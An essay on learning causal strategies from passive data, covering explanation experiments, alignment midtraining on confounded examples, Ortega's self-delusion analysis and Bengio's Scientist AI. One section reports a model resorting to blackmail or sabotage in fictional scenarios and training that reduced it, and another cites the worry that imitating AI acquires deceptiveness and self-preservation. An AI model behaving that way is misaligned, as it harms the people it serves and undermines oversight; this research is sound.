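The reinforcement-learning agents in *Tell me why!* depended on explanations even more. The table gives the percentage of correct choices at the end of training. The last two rows come from the basic version of the game, which has no wand and requires only one choice. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues built this version both as a flat grid and as a three-dimensional room.

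| Task for the active agents | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Easy experiments with the wand | 96.9% | 24.0% |
| Hard experiments with the wand | 90.5% | 24.6% |
| Finding the odd one out, flat grid | 91.3% | 61.9% |
| Finding the odd one out, 3D room | 92.7% | 29.5% |

Without explanations, the active agents did no better at the wand game than random guessing. They had a good reason to experiment, since a correct final choice was worth ten times as much as a correct choice in an earlier trial. But an agent can learn that experimenting is rewarded only after it has, by chance, transformed an object, picked up the right one, remembered what happened and acted on it several trials later. An imitator sees this whole sequence in every recording. In the slides for their 2023 talk, Lampinen and colleagues note that explanations made a smaller difference to the imitators,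 and suggest that this is because the expert's behaviour already reveals a lot about the task.

The imitators learned from an expert that always knew how to experiment, while the active agents started from nothing, so the comparison doesn't show that passive learning is better than active learning in this game. It does suggest that demonstrations and explanations can partly substitute for each other. A learner with expert recordings still benefits from explanations, but depends on them less than one without them.

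Explanations helped where an easy feature distracted the agent from a harder one that it also needed. In the flat version of the basic game, where an object's position in the room could also be the relevant dimension, agents without explanations learned to use position, which was the easiest feature, and to some extent colour, but they hardly learned shape or texture. When Lampinen, Roy and colleagues made only position and colour relevant, agents learned just as fast without explanations as with them.

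Having more to predict does not by itself explain the benefit, either. The agents on the flat grid also had to reconstruct the whole picture, a far more detailed target than a short explanation. Agents without explanations still did poorly, while agents with explanations did well even when Lampinen, Roy and colleagues removed the reconstruction task. Unlike the picture, the explanations pick out the few features that are relevant to the reward.

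### When the rewards fit three rules equally well

In the wand game, the rewards are enough to work out which dimension matters. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues also designed a version in which the rewards aren't enough, and Lampinen and colleagues repeated it with imitators.

There is no wand in this version. In each training episode, one object differs from the other three in colour, shape and texture at once. For example, there might be three solid purple squares and one striped green triangle. The triangle earns the reward, and the expert picks it up. "Choose the odd colour", "choose the odd shape" and "choose the odd texture" all account for this equally well. They also account equally well for every other episode, so

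P(actions and rewards | colour rule) = P(actions and rewards | shape rule) = P(actions and rewards | texture rule).

No number of extra recordings would change this. In the language of causal inference, the three features are perfectly confounded.

The experimenters then trained agents with explanations that mentioned only one dimension, which was colour for one group, shape for another and texture for a third. For the same striped green triangle, the explanation might be that the object is uniquely green, uniquely a triangle or uniquely striped.

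The networks started with no knowledge of language, so they also had to learn that "triangle" refers to a shape. They can't learn this from a single episode, because the triangle in it may also be, say, green and striped. But the next triangle may be red and solid, and the sentence will still contain "triangle", so only the shape predicts the word across episodes. This works because colours, shapes and textures recombine from one episode to the next, even though the rewarded object is always unique in all three.

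The test used the arrangement in the table above, where a different object is unique in each dimension. Lampinen and colleagues report that the imitators consistently chose according to the dimension in their explanations, and describe the generalisation as "nearly perfect". The imitators' results appear only in a chart, but *Tell me why!* gives figures for the active agents, averaged over three training runs.

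| Dimension | Choices that followed it, after explanations about it | Choices that followed it, after no explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 95.5% | 55.4% |
| Shape | 87.5% | 24.2% |
| Texture | 86.2% | 15.4% |

Agents without explanations preferred colour, the easiest of the three features for the network to pick up, even though the rewards did not favour it. Explanations about texture overrode this preference and raised the share of texture choices from 15.4% to 86.2%.

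*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports a related benefit for classifiers, which sort examples into categories. On three datasets where misleading features correlated strongly with the right answers, the models trained with stated reasons were the most accurate on clean test data.

### Why this does not break the limits on confounded data

The equation above still holds, so the actions and rewards alone can't distinguish the three rules. The agents also had the sentences, whose content depended on a choice the experimenters had made. Formal limits on what a learner can recover from confounded records depend on the information in those records, so the limit for actions and rewards alone doesn't apply when the records also include these sentences.

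Pearl's argument was about systems that learn from data alone, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations could connect such systems to the world outside their data. This seems right if the person who wrote the explanation learned the cause from the world, for instance by experimenting. The learner then benefits from someone else's experiment without seeing it. But it can't check the explanation against recordings that fit every rule equally well.

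The sentences in the confounded game were also weaker evidence than they may seem, because they didn't rule out any of the three possible rules. The rewarded object was uniquely green, but it was also uniquely a triangle, so a true sentence about its colour left the other rules open. A human pupil might infer that a teacher who only talks about colour must think colour is what matters, but the networks probably did nothing so sophisticated. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues point out that nothing in the explanations directly tied the reward to one dimension over the others. They propose instead that predicting the sentences drew the network's attention to a feature. Once the network had a good representation of shape, for example, it could easily learn a rule based on shape.

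The term "deconfounding", used in both papers, is slightly misleading here. In a medical study, it means finding out which of several correlated factors really affects the patient. The confounded game had no real cause to find among its correlated features. The three groups trained in identical worlds with identical rewards and learned three different rules. If shape had been the real cause, the group given explanations about colour would have made mostly wrong choices. The experiment shows that explanations can determine which rule a learner adopts when its data fit several, but not that the learner will adopt the correct one.

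Explanations therefore helped agents with the wand learn how to find the answer through their own experiments, whereas in the confounded version the explanations themselves served as the answer. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that the confounded experiments do not directly involve interventions. They did not test what would happen if an agent learned to follow colour from one-sided explanations and then received a wand. The agent might use it to check whether colour matters, or it might keep following colour without testing anything else.

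### Irrelevant and misleading explanations

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues tested irrelevant explanations. In one condition, on about 10% of steps, the agent had to predict a random sentence from those that could have occurred in the current room. The sentence was about objects in the room but had nothing to do with what the agent was doing. In another, the sentences came at random from all those the game could produce, so they usually didn't fit the room either.

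In every task, agents trained with sentences that did not fit the room did about as well as agents trained without explanations. This rules out the idea that predicting structured text improves learning whatever the text says. Sentences that fitted the room but not the agent's behaviour helped in the basic odd-one-out game, although learning was much slower. In the wand game they did not help, and only agents with fully relevant explanations learned to experiment.

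These random sentences often described the room incorrectly but did no obvious harm. A network can't predict random text from what it sees, so it can only learn how often each word occurs, which has no bearing on its actions.

Neither paper tested explanations that were systematically false, and their effect would depend on how they were false. Suppose that in the wand game the sentences always contained "shape" when colour mattered, "texture" when shape mattered and "colour" when texture mattered. This would probably not harm an agent that learned its words from scratch, because the sentences would still depend on the hidden dimension and the agent would learn unusual meanings for the three words. It could mislead a language model that already knew what "shape" meant.

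A false explanation would do the most damage where it doesn't affect the rewards. In the wand game, an agent that acted on a false explanation of the hidden dimension would make a different final choice from the expert, and the action loss would penalise it. In the confounded game, every explanation leads to the same actions during training, so nothing would correct a false one until the features no longer coincided. The three groups illustrate this, since at most one of them could have been right if only one dimension mattered.

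This matters for internet text, where many explanations are wrong. In their talk, Lampinen and colleagues gave conspiracy theories as an example and cautioned that explanations might overcome confounding "only if they are present and accurate". An incorrect explanation of an experiment would be most harmful where the reported results also fit it.

### Explanatory documents and ambiguous examples in language models

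In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on language models with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. The dispatcher could either follow a charter, a set of rules about qualifications and whose turn it is, or choose the cheapest crew.

The models first trained on a large number of synthetic documents, such as memos and blog posts, about dispatchers who follow one of these two approaches. They then trained on 8,192 worked assignments in which both approaches lead to the same choice. In one assignment, a voyage has a difficulty of 4, and the charter requires a crew with a skill of at least 4. Only one crew, Kest, qualifies, and it is also the cheapest, at 405 coins in total against 510 for the next cheapest. Like the striped green triangle, this example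 fits either approach, and the recorded answer is Kest, with no reason given.

In the test, the two approaches led to different choices. The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the charter 90% of the time after training on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of documents about the charter. After training on documents about profit, it chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The documents determined how the model generalised from the same ambiguous examples, much as one-sided explanations had for the small agents.

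Baines and colleagues then went further than either odd-one-out study by replacing 2% of the examples (164 of 8,192) with ones that contradicted the documents. The model that had read about the charter now followed it 13% of the time, down from 90%. The model that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%. A small number of examples that distinguished the two rules therefore outweighed a very large amount of text about which one to follow.

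This would help a learner with false explanations, because a few unambiguous examples might correct them, but it is less desirable if the explanations are right and the few conflicting examples are mistakes. In either case, what the model could recite poorly predicted its behavior. After training on the conflicting examples, the model still discussed and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

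How the model learned from the assignments also mattered. In a smaller model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, documents about the charter raised the rate of charter choices by 34% over a control model when the model imitated recorded answers. When it learned from rewards instead, without written reasoning, the difference was only 8%. In *Tell me why!*, by contrast, explanations strongly affected agents that learned from rewards. One possible reason is that those agents kept predicting explanations throughout their training, while Baines and colleagues' model had finished with the documents before it started earning rewards. No experiment has yet separated the effect of this timing from the many other differences between the two studies. Most of Baines and colleagues' results also come from a single training run per condition, so small differences between their models may be due to chance.

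Demonstrations can also include reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional scenarios where this would serve its goal. They trained it on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant that resisted similar temptations, which reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. They then produced new transcripts with instructions that encouraged the assistant to reason openly about its ethics and values, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant behaved equally well in both sets, but training on the new transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%.

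The stated reasons probably account for much of this improvement, since a record of good conduct alone doesn't show why the assistant behaved well. But the instructions may also have changed the responses in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reasons as cleanly as the odd-one-out experiments do. Text can also make a model less likely to learn a behaviour in its examples. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) found that models were less likely to pick up an undesired behaviour when the training prompts had explicitly asked for it.

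All of these explanations accompanied behaviour that the model could also see. Baines and colleagues tested explanations of behaviour that it could not see. Their charter had seven rules for choosing a crew. The worked assignments in this experiment followed all seven but depended on only five, and the other two appeared only in the documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed these two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not read about the charter. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Both models had fully learned the five rules that the assignments demonstrated.

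Many of the documents described dispatchers applying the two rules to particular cases, and even these modest gains came partly from those examples. When Baines and colleagues replaced those documents with general descriptions of the same rules, the gains shrank in both models. If the same holds for experimentation, a textbook that only describes a method of testing would teach it less reliably than one that also works through experiments that use it.

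## A language model prompted with recorded experiments

A language model can also receive recorded experiments in its prompt, with no further training. Lampinen and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022, written records of four odd-one-out games and then had it play a fifth. By 2026, researchers had tested GPT-5, a much stronger model, on a blicket-style task. But the Chinchilla result remains useful evidence because the model had learned only by predicting the next word of existing text. Developers often train later models further by letting them act and rewarding good results, so if one of those models experiments well, it's hard to know how much of that ability came from passive learning.

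### The odd-one-out game in words

Lampinen and colleagues simplified the game for Chinchilla. This version had three objects instead of four and no room to walk around in. All three were identical at the start of each experiment, so changing one always made it unique. The program then picked up the changed object automatically, which removed the hard experiments that the small agents had faced.

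One of the example games went like this:

| Trial | Objects | Change | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | three striped white squares | A turns pink | no |
| 2 | three striped black ellipses | B becomes a trapezoid | yes |
| 3 | three solid red pentagons | C becomes striped | no |
| 4 | A: solid purple ellipse; B: solid green trapezoid; C: striped green ellipse | none allowed | yes, for choosing B |

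A sentence after each trial explains the result. The first rules out colour as the rewarding dimension, and the second identifies shape. Before the final choice, a few lines of reasoning explain that B is correct because the game rewards a unique shape, and B is a trapezoid while A and C are ellipses.

In all four example games, the rewarding dimension was one of the same two, such as colour or shape. In the fifth game, it was the third dimension, in this case texture. Lampinen and colleagues held out each dimension in turn. This was a harder test than the small agents had faced, because those agents had seen rewards for every dimension in their recordings.

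Chinchilla made each decision by multiple choice. Lampinen and colleagues calculated the probability the model assigned to each option as a continuation of the text, and took the most probable one. The model first picked an object and then which of its dimensions to change. The program added the new feature and the reward to the prompt, and the model wrote its own explanation of the result. It also wrote out its reasoning before the last choice. Everything it wrote stayed in the prompt and could influence its later decisions.

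### Results with and without explanations

Chinchilla could usually apply the strategy to the third dimension when the examples included both explanations and reasoning. Without either, it had some success when one of the two familiar dimensions earned the reward, but it did not generalise to the third. Including only explanations or only reasoning improved the average result substantially, though less reliably than including both. Lampinen and colleagues also tried adding general instructions to each game, saying that the player must find a unique object and can sometimes change one first. These may have helped a little. The paper shows the scores in charts, without exact percentages.

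Explanations probably helped by dividing a difficult inference into easy steps. In the examples, the explanation after a reward always named the dimension that had just changed. If changing the texture earns a reward, a model that continues this pattern will write that the game rewards a unique texture. The examples then show how to use such a sentence to choose the right object. Without this text, the model has to connect a reward from an earlier trial to a feature of the final objects in one step.

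Chinchilla did worse when the held-out dimension was colour or shape than when it was texture. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model may have been biased towards certain features. The order of the tests might also explain the difference. The expert in the examples always tested colour, then shape, then texture. If the model did the same, a reward for texture would come just before the final choice, while two failed experiments would come between a reward for colour and that choice.

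In another test, a fourth object appeared without warning in the final trial. This object was not unique in any dimension. In the example above, it could be a solid green ellipse. Chinchilla's accuracy fell somewhat but stayed far above the 25% expected from random guessing.

### When the expert stops experimenting

The expert in these examples tested all three dimensions, even after finding the successful one. Lampinen and colleagues also tried examples from an expert that kept to the successful dimension for the remaining trials, as the small agents' expert had. The table shows why this difference between the experts mattered when texture was the held-out dimension.

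| Rewarding dimension | Expert that tests everything | Expert that stops after a success |
|---|---|---|
| Colour (in the examples) | colour works, shape fails, texture fails | colour works three times |
| Shape (in the examples) | colour fails, shape works, texture fails | colour fails, shape works twice |
| Texture (in the test) | colour fails, shape fails, texture works | colour fails, shape fails, texture works |

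In the examples, the second expert never tests texture and never has two failed experiments in a row. With these examples, Chinchilla did somewhat worse even when colour or shape determined the reward, and far worse when texture did.

The score covers only the final choice, so Chinchilla may have failed to test texture, or may have tested it and misused the result. Either way, the strategy it learned from the examples was narrower than the expert's. A person who had seen colour and shape fail would probably try texture next, even without an example of someone doing so. Lampinen and colleagues point out that more examples might have solved the problem.

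### What came from the prompt and what from pretraining

The prompt supplied the order of the tests, the form of the explanations and the rule that the final choice should follow the earlier reward. Chinchilla already knew from pretraining, its original training on text, that stripes are a texture and a trapezoid is a shape, while the small agents had to learn such distinctions from scratch. The "new" dimension was therefore new to Chinchilla only as a source of reward. When the expert tested everything, the examples even included texture experiments, although these always failed.

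There were also only three different experiments to choose from, because the three objects in an experiment were identical and only the choice of dimension mattered. A random guess in the final trial would be right a third of the time.

For each condition, Lampinen and colleagues sampled ten candidate prompts, tried each on the same 20 games and kept the best. Those games used only the two familiar dimensions, so the selection revealed nothing about the third. On 20 games, a prompt with a true success rate of 60% would typically score about 11 percentage points above or below that, so the chosen prompt may have scored best partly by luck. The results show what Chinchilla could do with a carefully chosen prompt, but are weaker evidence of how it would respond to four arbitrary records of experiments.

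Choosing the prompt also required 200 live games per condition. Chinchilla's parameters never changed, but people used the results of its actions to decide which recordings to put in its prompt. This departs slightly from purely passive learning.

Lampinen and colleagues don't report testing the model without examples, which could have shown whether pretraining alone had taught it the strategy. Even the prompts with instructions contained examples. Their test shows that a passively trained model can pick up and extend a strategy from a handful of records, but not that Chinchilla would have tested each dimension separately without them.

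### Do language models only recite causal facts?

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argued that language models recite causal knowledge from their training text and cannot reason causally. One starting point was Pearl's dismissal of large models on social media as "castles in the air", which came before the interview in which he reconsidered his proof.

Zečević and colleagues wanted to explain why models without causal knowledge of their own still answer many causal questions correctly. Their example is the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates, which they attribute to national wealth.

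A table of chocolate consumption and laureates doesn't reveal this confounder, but an article stating that wealth drives both would. Zečević and colleagues call a causal model "meta" to another if observations of the first can answer questions about interventions in the second. Here, the article is an observation from the first model, and the countries belong to the second. A language model can learn to associate questions about chocolate and Nobel prizes with answers about wealth. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, this is because the relevant fact was in its training data and repeating it minimised its training error.

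They acknowledge that they could not prove this, because nobody can realistically identify the causal models behind a whole training corpus. They mainly tested how well models answered questions. One set had 20 questions about chains of causes, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 got 45% right and another model, Luminous, got 50%. GPT-4 got them all right, but an earlier version of the questions was already public and may have been in its training data.

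In one of their tests, GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about causal chains between invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. This is difficult to explain as reciting facts, because no article could have described what a Quab causes. GPT-4 must have applied a general pattern to the statements in the questions, although it could have learned that pattern from text.

Chinchilla's game raises the same difficulty for the conjecture. The right object depended on the results of tests in that particular game, so the model could not have read the answer anywhere. It also could not have simply favoured one dimension, because it had some success when the familiar dimensions earned the reward. Even if the model recited a method instead of a fact, as Zečević and colleagues could reply, a method can produce facts that nobody has written down, which they said we should not expect of language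 models.

They also wrote that when a prompt contains worked examples, it becomes impossible to tell whether a model understands the task or just mirrors the reasoning it has seen. Luminous improved from 50% to 75% on the causal chains when it received a worked example. However, answering "yes" to every question would also have scored 75%, and with some prompts Luminous did give the same answer every time. The objection applies directly to Chinchilla too. Chinchilla could not have succeeded by always giving the same answer, since the right object appeared in a random position, but it may still have been mirroring the examples with one word replaced. Its difficulties with the second expert suggest that it relied heavily on the content of the examples.

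The evidence therefore counts against the claim that language models can only repeat causal facts, though they may still usually do so. Lampinen similarly said on the Causal Bandits Podcast that his results contradicted the causal-parrot hypothesis to some extent.

### What written text contains

Zečević and colleagues give two main reasons for doubting that a language model can be causal. The model learns from text rather than physical measurements, and Pearl's hierarchy rules out causal conclusions from purely observational data. They illustrate the first reason with the fact that altitude affects temperature. A scientist could infer this from readings taken in many cities and mountain ranges, whereas a language model can learn it from an encyclopedia.

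Lampinen and colleagues reply that text contains records of experiments as well as finished conclusions. Lampinen mentions scientific articles and posts on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. A programmer might report that a page loads slowly, that it loads quickly with a certain plug-in turned off, and that the delay returns with the plug-in back on. Such a post records interventions, outcomes and an explanation, and shows a way of finding faults that works on other programs.

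Lampinen also counts ordinary conversation, because everything a person says intervenes in the conversation. This example is weaker because people tend to apologise when the other person is already angry. A reader of many conversations might therefore find that angry replies often follow apologies. As with the doctor's prescriptions, the reader can judge an apology's effect only if the text shows what prompted it.

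Writers also leave out many of their failures. Someone who has tried nine useless fixes will often post only the tenth, which worked. Readers can still learn the fix, but they see fewer examples of how to continue after a failed test. Chinchilla did much worse on texture when its examples showed no consecutive failures, so such omissions in pretraining data could matter, though Lampinen and colleagues did not study them.

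No one has established how much of Chinchilla's training text described experiments. Lampinen inferred from the model's success that the text described enough of them for the model to discover some causal strategies. This is plausible, but the four examples in the prompt also demonstrated the strategy, so the result is only indirect evidence of what the model learned in pretraining.

### Predicting writers who have goals

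People usually write about experiments to find something out or to tell others what they have found. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that predicting such text well requires a model to represent what the writer believes and wants. He claimed that a language model reading a text sometimes infers a partial representation of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that this representation then influences what the model writes next, much as a person's intentions influence what they say.

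Andreas illustrated this with an artificial encyclopedia. One group of authors believed one set of statements, a second group believed another, and a third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each article had a single, unnamed author. He trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each. By the fifth word or symbol of an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's group from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for articles by the first group, it produced that group's statements 89% of the time.

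A similar effect occurred with real text. Andreas describes an experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One of its neurons came to indicate whether a review was positive or negative, and predicted this for film reviews with 92% accuracy. The researchers could make the network write positive or negative reviews by fixing the neuron at a high or low value.

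Andreas does not conclude that a language model is an agent. The encyclopedia network had no consistent beliefs because it wrote as a different author from one article to the next, but it could act like any of them when put in the right state. A prompt can also put a model in such a state, which suggests another way to understand Chinchilla's game. The four examples may have taught the model less than they seem to, and mainly indicated that the writer tests each dimension and then uses the results.

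Chinchilla's poor results with the second expert limit how strongly the experiment supports Andreas's argument. If Chinchilla had represented the writer as someone trying to find the rewarding dimension, it should have predicted that the writer would test texture after colour and shape had failed. The results suggest that it either did not represent this goal or did not reliably act on it. Lampinen and colleagues say only that their findings may support Andreas's argument, because pursuing goals in unfamiliar causal systems is an important part of agency.

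### A predictor that designs experiments without running them

If passive training on human text can produce goal-directed behaviour, it may also reproduce unwanted goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI that only imitates people could acquire human traits, such as deceptiveness or a drive for self-preservation, that would be dangerous in a system with superhuman abilities. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain human behaviour instead of imitating it. Their paper is a research plan and does not report a working system.

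The Scientist AI would have two parts. The first would generate causal theories that explain the data and assign each theory a probability. The second would use those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. Both would train passively, on a fixed dataset with no feedback from the outside world.

The proposal also addresses the problem that much written text is false. A conventional language model learns to continue a text whether or not it is true. The Scientist AI would instead try to explain why someone wrote each statement. The statement may be true, or the writer may have been mistaken or had a reason to lie. The system could therefore consider an explanation in its training data without accepting it as true.

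It would not learn to experiment by copying an expert. Bengio and colleagues want it to favour experiments that are likely to reduce its uncertainty about which theory is right. This expected reduction is called information gain:

information gain = uncertainty before the experiment − average uncertainty after it.

In the four-object blicket machine example from the background section, six hypotheses remained after the machine stayed dark with A and lit up with A and B. If they are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. The table compares three possible tests.

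| Objects on the machine | Hypotheses left if it lights up | Hypotheses left if it stays dark | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5 | 1 | 0.65 bits |
| C | 2 | 4 | 0.92 bits |
| C and D | 3 | 3 | 1 bit |

Testing B alone could identify the correct hypothesis immediately, but five times out of six it would rule out only one hypothesis. Testing C and D together always rules out three, so it provides more information on average.

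Real scientific questions have too many possible experiments to list, so Bengio and colleagues would train a network to propose them, using simulated results. The system would pick a candidate experiment, draw a theory from those that fit the data, and then draw a result that the theory predicts. Repeating this many times would show which experiments best distinguish between theories, without anyone carrying them out. People would then run or simulate the proposed experiments and add the results to the dataset, and the cycle would repeat.

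This method does not need recordings of good experimenters, but it depends on which theories are considered. If the correct theory is not among them, an experiment that would have revealed the mistake may look uninformative. Bengio and colleagues recognise that no feasible amount of computation can guarantee that the system has considered every good theory. They suggest at least including all the theories that human scientists have already proposed.

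They also describe how someone could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by including its earlier outputs and the resulting observations in each new question. Lampinen and colleagues did essentially this with Chinchilla when they added each choice and its reward to the prompt. A system trained only to predict can become an experimenter because of how people use it. To prevent this, the Scientist AI would keep no memory from one question to the next. New experimental results would still reach it through the dataset, but people would decide which experiments to run.

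## An imitator that mistakes its own actions for evidence

When Chinchilla played the odd-one-out game, each of its choices became part of the text from which it predicted the next one. In its training text, such choices had come from people, who often had reasons they didn't write down, so a choice could be evidence of something the text left out. For example, if a doctor prescribes the expensive treatment, the patient is probably very ill. But when a model guesses "expensive treatment", the guess isn't evidence about the patient, and the model makes a mistake if it treats the guess like the doctor's decision.

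An imitator makes an error when it treats its own action as evidence about a hidden fact that the demonstrator knew. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this error self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*. They argue that because of it, copying an expert's predicted actions fails in general, even if the predictions are perfect. Their result is compatible with the success of the imitators in the graph experiments, although the two seem to conflict.

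### A prize in one of two boxes

In Ortega and colleagues' simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and opens that box. Each recording shows which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew. Half the recordings therefore show a prize in box 1, and the other half show a prize in box 2.

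A model trained on these recordings correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and that the box the expert opens always contains the prize.

Now the model has to choose for itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. Before anyone looks inside, it predicts what the box contains:

P(prize | a) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ | a) = 1.

Here a is the box opened, θ is the box with the prize, and the sum runs over both values of θ. The mistake is in P(θ | a), which puts the prize in box a with certainty. That is a sound inference from the expert's choice but not from a random one. The model's choice is an intervention, which cuts the arrow from θ to a and leaves the chances for θ as they were:

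P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ) = 1/2.

Whichever box the model had picked, it would have been equally certain.

Opening the box may not correct the model's mistake either. Someone who knows the rules and finds a frog in box 1 will conclude that the prize is in box 2. But no recording contains a frog, because the expert already knows where the prize is and never opens the wrong box. Conditioning on "box 1, frog" gives 0 ÷ 0, so the recordings don't determine what the model should predict next. They contain no examples of learning from a failed attempt, which an experimenter has to do.

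### Five arms, one of them better

Ortega and colleagues' second example is a slot machine with five arms, played over several rounds. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it with probability only 0.6, and pulls each other arm with probability 0.1. The imitator sees the pulls and rewards, and starts by giving each arm a 0.20 probability of being the best.

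Suppose that the imitator pulls arm 3 and gets no reward.

| | If arm 3 is best | If a given other arm is best |
|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Chance that the expert would pull arm 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Chance of no reward from arm 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| New belief, conditioning on the pull | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| New belief, treating the pull as an intervention | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Conditioning multiplies the first three rows, which gives 0.030 for arm 3 and 0.015 for each of the other four. Arm 3's posterior probability is then 0.030 ÷ 0.090 = 0.33. Treating the pull as an intervention leaves out the second row, and the probability is 0.05 ÷ 0.65 = 0.08. Conditioning on the pull therefore makes arm 3 the most likely candidate after a failure that should make it the least likely.

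This happens because the expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, while a missing reward only divides the odds that the arm is best by three. Each unrewarded pull therefore doubles the imitator's odds for arm 3 against any other arm. After five unrewarded pulls in a row, the imitator would put the chance that arm 3 is best at 89%, when the right figure is about 0.1%.

Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 rounds for each treatment, with arm 1 as the best arm. When the imitator conditioned on its own pulls, it found arm 1 in one run and kept pulling it. In another, it never tried arm 1 and pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although that arm paid out only five times.

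The remaining run shows how wrong the imitator's inference can be. By the tenth round, the imitator had won two of its five pulls of arm 2 and its only pull of each of arms 1 and 4. Conditioning on these pulls gives arm 2 a 98% chance of being the best arm. Treating them as interventions gives arm 2 a 5% chance and arms 1 and 4 a 41% chance each. The imitator pulled arm 2 in nine of the last ten rounds and never went back to arm 1.

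When the imitator treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more arms at first and then settled on arm 1 in all three runs. Three runs are too few to show how often self-delusion leads to the wrong arm, but the probabilities show why a self-deluded imitator rarely recovers. Once convinced that a wrong arm is best, it pulls that arm 60% of the time, as the expert would, and counts each pull as evidence for its belief. On average, this false evidence outweighs the evidence against the arm from its low rewards.

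The correct treatment is equivalent to Thompson sampling. In each round, the imitator draws an arm at random, weighted by its current beliefs about which arm is best, and then acts as the expert would if that arm were the best. The random draw makes the imitator explore, which the expert never had to do. Ortega and colleagues note that the imitator's behaviour converges to the expert's under broad conditions.

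However, the imitator explores only through actions that some expert would take. If the machine had a button that revealed the best arm, an expert who already knew the answer would have no reason to press it, so the imitator wouldn't learn to press it either. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) identifies this as a common reason why imitating a better-informed expert fails.

### Asking the expert afterwards

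An imitator can calculate the correct belief only if it has a model of how the hidden fact influenced the expert. A network trained on sequences of actions and results usually has no such model. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose a training method, counterfactual teaching, that produces the right behaviour without one. On the slot machine, it would work as follows:

1. The trainer picks the best arm at random and tells the expert, but not the learner.
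2. The learner gives each arm a probability of being the expert's next choice, and draws its own choice from these probabilities.
3. The expert says which arm it would have pulled. The learner's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that arm.
4. The machine responds to the learner's pull. The pull and its result go into the learner's history, but the expert's answer does not.

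The learner is penalized only for giving a low probability to the arm the expert would have pulled, not for the arm it pulled itself. Because the learner is never told which arm is best, its pulls can depend only on its own history. The pulls therefore provide no information about the best arm beyond their results.

The right prediction after an unrewarded pull of arm 3 depends on who pulled it, even though the history looks the same either way. Arm 3 is the best arm in 8% of the episodes in which the learner has pulled it without a reward. The expert therefore names arm 3 in 0.6 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.92, or about 14%, of those episodes, and the learner has to predict 14% to minimise its loss. In recordings where the expert pulled arm 3 without a reward, the expert's next pull is arm 3 in 27% of cases.

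This is awkward for language models because either the model or its user may write any part of the text. Ortega and colleagues count eight possible histories of three binary symbols, but 64 if each symbol could come from either source, and the model would have to learn the right prediction for each. They compare tracking the source of each symbol to the way the human motor system sends the senses a copy of its commands, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.

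### Why more recordings do not help

Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who is available throughout training. With recordings alone, it fails as soon as the learner chooses a different action from the expert. Suppose the expert in a recording pulled arm 1 and the learner pulls arm 3. The recording doesn't show whether arm 3 would have given a reward, or what the expert would have done next.

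Switching to a different recording in which the expert began with arm 3 would bring back the bias that the trainer wanted to avoid. Arm 3 is the best arm in 60% of those recordings, but in only 20% of the episodes in which the learner chooses it. It therefore pays out on 55% of first pulls in the recordings, but would pay out on only 35% of the learner's.

With more recordings, the trainer could measure the 55% more precisely, but the learner needs the 35%. Ortega and colleagues emphasise that the problem remains even if the dataset contains every possible sequence of actions and results.

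A better analysis of the same recordings cannot solve this problem either. Imagine a game in which a mechanism puts the prize into whichever box the player opens. Recordings of this game would look exactly like those of the expert who knew where the prize was, just as the different wirings of the two lamps produced the same recordings. But in this game the model would be right to expect the prize every time. As Ortega and colleagues point out, certainty is correct if the action determines the contents of the box, and a delusion if the contents determined the action.

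Ortega and colleagues conclude that a learner with only recordings needs assumptions about what the demonstrator might have known. In 2021, they considered building such assumptions into this kind of training an open problem.

Self-delusion is also different from the build-up of mistakes that Lampinen described. A common remedy for that build-up is DAgger, an algorithm in which an expert says what to do in situations the learner has reached. Counterfactual teaching uses the same kind of help to correct the bias that arises when the expert knows a fact hidden from the learner. A learner that already predicts the expert perfectly gains little from DAgger if nothing is hidden, but even perfect prediction doesn't remove this bias.

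### When past actions carry no false evidence

In many recordings, though, the demonstrator's actions reveal nothing that isn't already in the record. To see when this is so, write hₜ for everything recorded before step t, aₜ for the action and oₜ for its result. Conditioning on a whole history gives

P(θ | history) ∝ P(θ) × Π P(aₜ | θ, hₜ) × P(oₜ | θ, hₜ, aₜ),

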